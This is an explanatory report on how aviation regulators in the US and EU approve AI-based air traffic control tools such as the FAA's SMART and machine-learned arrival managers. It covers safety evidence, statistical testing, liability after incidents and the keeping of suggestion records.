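Before controllers use a new tool, somebody has to show that it is acceptably safe, even if it only makes suggestions. In the United States the FAA both runs air traffic control and approves its own equipment, so much of this evidence stays inside the agency. European countries generally separate the organisation that provides the service from the authority that approves it.

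### What the FAA has to show

In the FAA's safety risk management process, staff first describe the change, then list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. They must reduce any high risk before the change goes ahead. Named officials sign to accept the remaining risk.

Suppose a sequencing tool lists a heavy aircraft as a medium once in every 100,000 landings, so the aircraft behind gets too small a gap. At an airport with 200,000 landings a year, controllers who catch eight in ten of these errors would miss one every two and a half years on average, while those who catch only four in ten would miss more than one a year. The rating therefore depends heavily on the share of errors controllers catch, and the assessment needs evidence for that figure.

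The in-service decision comes later in the FAA's acquisition process. Officials decide whether a system is ready for operational use, including whether staff have training and technicians can maintain it. They normally decide this after the first site has used the system and before the other sites get it.

Federal policy adds a third layer for AI. White House budget director Vought's (2025) memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. An agency must test the system before use, train its operators, monitor it afterwards and let users give feedback. It must also complete an impact assessment and have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review it. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver.

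M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions in the safety-critical functions of traffic control systems, so the presumption does not cover all AI in air traffic control. An agency can rebut this presumption in writing, but human oversight alone does not exempt a system.

The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so most older arrival managers fall outside it. It still covers a simple model trained on data, because its definition of AI has no minimum complexity. Two programs could therefore suggest the same landing order but be subject to different federal requirements.

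### What is known about SMART's approval

It is not publicly known whether the FAA completed these steps for SMART, and Ryan reported that lawmakers were still asking in late November. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with the FAA's administrator partly reassured Representative Don Beyer. The conversation was private, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the steps were completed.

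The FAA has a reasonable argument that SMART is not high-impact. SMART's advice concerns traffic flow, several people review it, and controllers still separate the aircraft. The argument is weaker if managers usually adopt the advice without much checking, because SMART would then be the main basis for their decisions. Those decisions could affect safety, even though they concern traffic flow, by sending too many aircraft to a short-staffed sector.

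SMART's first weeks around Washington may also have qualified as a pilot program. M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That exemption would be hard to justify once SMART covered all 22 en route centers. At that point, if SMART is covered AI, the FAA needed to meet the minimum practices, obtain a waiver or determine in writing that SMART was not high-impact. Agencies must generally publish summaries of these waivers and determinations, so the FAA could answer much of this question without releasing technical details.

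The FAA also has more control over its own approvals than other parts of the Transportation Department. Under the department's AI policy, its chief AI officer reviews new and high-impact uses of AI, but delegates approval of the FAA's, as the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) explains. This makes sense because the FAA knows air traffic control best. It also means that the agency that wants to launch a tool may be the one that decides whether the tool is ready. (The published policy is dated August 26, 2026, but gives its effective date as "JULY XX".)

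### Europe's unfinished rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation. Until both proposals are final, a supplier of an arrival manager built with machine learning knows roughly what EASA wants but has no final AI rules to meet.

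In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and would not let safety-related systems keep learning while in use. A landing-time predictor could learn from last year's traffic, but it would then have to stay unchanged until its developers tested and released a new version.

Existing rules for air traffic equipment apply in the meantime. A service provider that wants to change its system must assess the safety of the change and notify its oversight authority, which may review the change before use. Since 2023 the EU has also had three routes for approving equipment. EASA certifies equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft or talk to pilots. Approved design organisations can declare that most navigation and surveillance equipment complies, and other equipment needs only a statement of compliance.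 EASA keeps detailed specifications for this ground equipment.

An arrival manager that only proposes an order would probably take the third route. Spacing markers like Heathrow's would be more likely to need a certificate in the EU, because controllers use them to judge whether a gap is safe. Classification depends on what the equipment does, so adding machine learning to an arrival manager would not automatically move it into a stricter class.

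The EU AI Act applies to air traffic control mostly indirectly. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, gives safety components in transport as an example of high-risk AI, but the Act's list of critical infrastructure includes road traffic and not air traffic. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Those requirements include automatic logs and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard its output, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias.

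An amendment in July 2026 put the same instruction into seven articles of the EU's aviation regulation and left the existing aviation authorities in charge (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). It also delayed the AI Act's main high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Those dates probably matter less for an arrival manager than the date EASA finishes its own rules.

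The Act's instruction covers only AI that counts as a safety component, which broadly means that it performs a safety function or that its failure would endanger people. A supplier could argue that a bad landing order causes only delay, because controllers keep the aircraft apart. Like the argument that a right to reject suggestions makes them safe, this depends on controllers checking the suggestions.

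### Why learned software is harder to assure

Engineers assure ordinary software largely by tracing each requirement, such as "a medium aircraft lands at least 150 seconds after a heavy one", to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They can also confirm that the tests have run every line of code.

Testing every line of code and tracing it to a requirement works badly for a neural network. The same few lines may produce every prediction, so a single test can run all the lines. What the network does depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can link any one of those numbers to a requirement. EASA notes that such a system's behaviour can't be separated from its data and the way it learned.

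Developers therefore rely more on statistical tests, which need a lot of data. If a predictor makes no serious errors in n independent tests, its developers can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 landings without a serious error, or 50 days of traffic at an airport with 600 arrivals a day. If only 1 percent of those landings took place in thunderstorms, developers can conclude only that the error rate in thunderstorms is below about 1 percent. Even that figure is optimistic, because errors are likely to cluster among flights in the same storm, so those landings are not independent tests.

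The amount of evidence needed to approve a tool should depend on how much people rely on its output. EASA suggests that some tools may need no separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. A controller who glances at a suggested landing order has not verified it in this way, because checking a landing time would mean repeating much of the calculation.

### Questions for a landing-time predictor

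Kim and colleagues' neural network for Incheon, described earlier, is a good example. They built it for research, so they understandably did not collect everything an authority would need.

The network's average error of 38 seconds could hide much larger errors on some flights. For example, the average would be 38 seconds if errors averaged 32 seconds on 95 percent of flights and 152 seconds on the other 5 percent. An authority would want separate results for storms, strong winds, each runway direction and very busy periods.

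EASA suggests questions that authorities can ask about an AI system's data, limits and role. Applied to the Incheon network, they might look like this:

| Subject | What an authority could ask | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Does its one year of flights include enough bad weather and unusual runway use? | A count of landings in each condition, including any the developers removed |
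| Test data | Did the network see similar flights during training? | Results from whole days kept out of training, since flights on the same day share weather and traffic |
| Stated uncertainty | When it gives a range with 90 percent confidence, is it right 90 percent of the time? | The share of landings within the range, in good and bad weather |
| Operating limits | Where and when may controllers use it? | Tested limits on distance, wind, traffic, runways and missing data |
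| Human role | What should the controller do when the prediction looks wrong? | Trials in which controllers receive some wrong predictions |
| Changes after launch | How will anyone notice that it has become less accurate? | Daily errors for each arrival route, with a threshold for switching it off |

The operating limits need to be specific enough for software to check before it shows a prediction. A program can check "within 70 nautical miles, on these arrival routes, with at least two minutes of continuous tracking", but "normal operations at Incheon" is too vague.

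The authority would then ask what happens outside those limits. The network's own uncertainty estimate is not enough, because it can be low even when the network's prediction is wrong in a situation unlike its training data. A separate check could compare the network's prediction with one from a conventional model of how the aircraft flies. If the two differed by more than two minutes, the arrival manager could use the conventional prediction and mark it as uncertain.

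The developers could test the check by replaying a typhoon, a runway closure and an hour with missing tracking data. They should report how often it misses a bad prediction and how often it rejects a good one. A check that rejects half of all predictions in ordinary rain would be safe but not very useful, and controllers might learn to ignore it.

A change at the airport can make an approved predictor inaccurate. If new procedures shorten every arrival by a minute, all the predicted times will be a minute late, but the suggested order may still be right. If they shorten only arrivals on the northern route, the order will be wrong for many pairs of aircraft due at nearly the same time. The developers would then have to retrain the network and test the new version, including on cases that the old one handled well.

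### Who answers for an incident

This section distinguishes between responsibility, accountability and liability because people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is the duty to do a task, such as keeping two aircraft apart. Accountability is the duty to explain how the task was done and to answer for the result. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or face a penalty.

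The software might list a heavy aircraft as a medium and suggest a 60-second gap behind it. If the controller accepts the suggestion and wake turbulence injures passengers in the next aircraft, the controller is responsible for the separation, and the correct aircraft type was in the flight data. But the controller should not be the only person held accountable. The service provider should explain why it used faulty data, and the supplier should explain why the software didn't detect the conflict between the two records. Whoever approved the tool should explain why they expected a busy controller to notice it.

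In the second case, the software suggests landing Flight A before Flight B. Flight A seems slow, so the controller rejects the suggestion and puts B first. The two aircraft then get too close. The controller is again responsible for the separation, but rejecting the suggestion was not itself a mistake. Investigators should ask whether the controller's plan was reasonable given what was known at the time. They can replay the software's order in a simulator, but they can't be sure it would have avoided the incident, because the controller and pilots would have acted differently.

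The second controller is likely to seem more at fault, because the record shows that this controller rejected an apparently better plan. The first controller can at least blame the software. If controllers expect this difference, accepting a doubtful suggestion becomes safer for their careers. An employer can reduce that pressure by judging both controllers against what a competent colleague would have done with the same time and information.

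Liability depends on the country. In the United States, people harmed by a federal controller's negligence generally sue the government, and the controller does not normally pay. The government admitted liability in December 2025 in a lawsuit over the collision near Reagan National. But US law protects many of the government's policy choices from such lawsuits. A claim that a controller left too little space between aircraft may therefore be easier to win than a claim that the FAA should not have adopted an AI tool, even if the tool contributed more to the accident.

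European criminal courts have sometimes held people other than the controller responsible. After two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic provider Skyguide. A new EU product liability law treats software as a product, which should make it easier for injured people to claim compensation from suppliers of defective software. The law is due to cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

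### The controllers' federation and the regulators

IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, has long supported automation that helps controllers, provided they remain active users and stay in control of the system. It also calls for clear legal responsibilities when controllers work with automated systems. Its policy is that controllers should not be liable for an incident caused by inaccurate data they could not check, or for a loss of separation caused by an automated system's instruction for resolving a conflict.

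Ryan reported that, under the FAA's position on SMART, controllers keep responsibility for separation. This position does not settle who should answer for a bad recommendation that makes the controller's job harder.

EASA agrees with IFATCA that a human needs a realistic role, but its draft guidance from June also covers systems whose human user may be remote or absent. The agency lists "who remains responsible" as a question authorities should ask about such systems, but it gives no general answer.

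IFATCA's rule on inaccurate data is fair, but "could not check" needs a definition. In the first case, the controller could in principle have checked the aircraft type. But with 40 arrivals an hour and no warning of an error, it may be unreasonable to expect this check for every aircraft. The approval documents should therefore state which parts of a suggestion the controller must verify and how long that takes. Investigators could then judge the controller against a duty that was set before the incident.

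### What a useful record contains

Existing radio and radar recordings usually don't show what the software suggested. A record of suggestions needs at least five things:

| Item | What it should include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The order or time, the software version and the input data | Engineers can reproduce the error |
| Display | What was visible on that controller's screen | The controller may never have seen the suggestion |
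| Response | Accepted, changed, rejected or no response | Silence is different from refusal |
| Timing | When the suggestion appeared and when the controller acted | Shows whether there was time to check it |
| Outcome | Landing times, gaps and effects on the aircraft behind | Shows whether the response helped |

Timing can change what a record means. Suppose that at 18:02:06 a controller tells the pilot of Flight 62 to fly at 180 knots, and at 18:02:10 the software suggests 200 knots. If the record left out the seconds, the controller would seem to have rejected the suggestion, even though the controller gave the instruction before the suggestion appeared.

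Keeping every version of each suggestion would take little storage. An airport with 600 arrivals a day, and three versions of one suggestion for each arrival, would produce about 657,000 entries a year, or 1.3 gigabytes at two kilobytes per entry. Full recordings of every screen would need far more.

International standards require air traffic organisations to keep voice and surveillance recordings for at least 30 days. That is often long enough to investigate an incident, but too short to study rare mistakes. If the system makes one suggestion per arrival and one in 2,000 is bad, an airport with about 600 arrivals a day would have about nine bad suggestions in 30 days and 110 in a year.

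The Transportation Department's AI policy requires the department to delete prompts and outputs from generative AI after seven days, and staff to move anything that counts as an official record to an approved system. It is unclear whether SMART uses generative AI. If it does, the FAA would need to save its recommendations, including the ones that managers reject, before they are deleted.

### Learning or surveillance

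Managers can use the same records to watch staff that engineers use to fix software. Looking at one person's decisions can be legitimate. A controller who accepts every suggestion within a second may need training or a lighter workload, and an investigator may need to know exactly what one controller saw before an incident.

But the records are much better for learning about the tool than for ranking controllers. A controller who handles 32,000 arrivals a year would see only about 16 bad suggestions if one in 2,000 is bad. If the controller rejected 12 of them, the measured rate would be 75 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 93 percent. Forty such controllers would see 640 bad suggestions between them, enough to measure the group's rate to within about three or four percentage points. (This assumes that somebody has reliably identified the bad suggestions, and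 that the controllers' decisions are independent.)

Using the records to discipline controllers could also make the records less accurate. Controllers might click "accept" and then give a different instruction, or follow suggestions they would otherwise have refused. Either would inflate the acceptance rate.

Aviation already has a principle for handling mistakes, called "just culture", which EU law applies to safety reporting. Under it, organisations do not punish staff for honest mistakes in line with their training and experience, but the principle does not protect gross negligence or deliberate violations. The FAA also has a voluntary reporting program that generally protects controllers who report their own errors.

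A provider could apply the same principle to suggestions by giving the records to a safety team instead of line managers. Engineers would see the records without names, and each controller could see their own. The team would identify a controller only after a serious incident or clear signs of danger, under rules agreed beforehand with the controllers' union. This would make it harder to spot a struggling controller early, so the provider would still need ordinary supervision and regular simulator checks.
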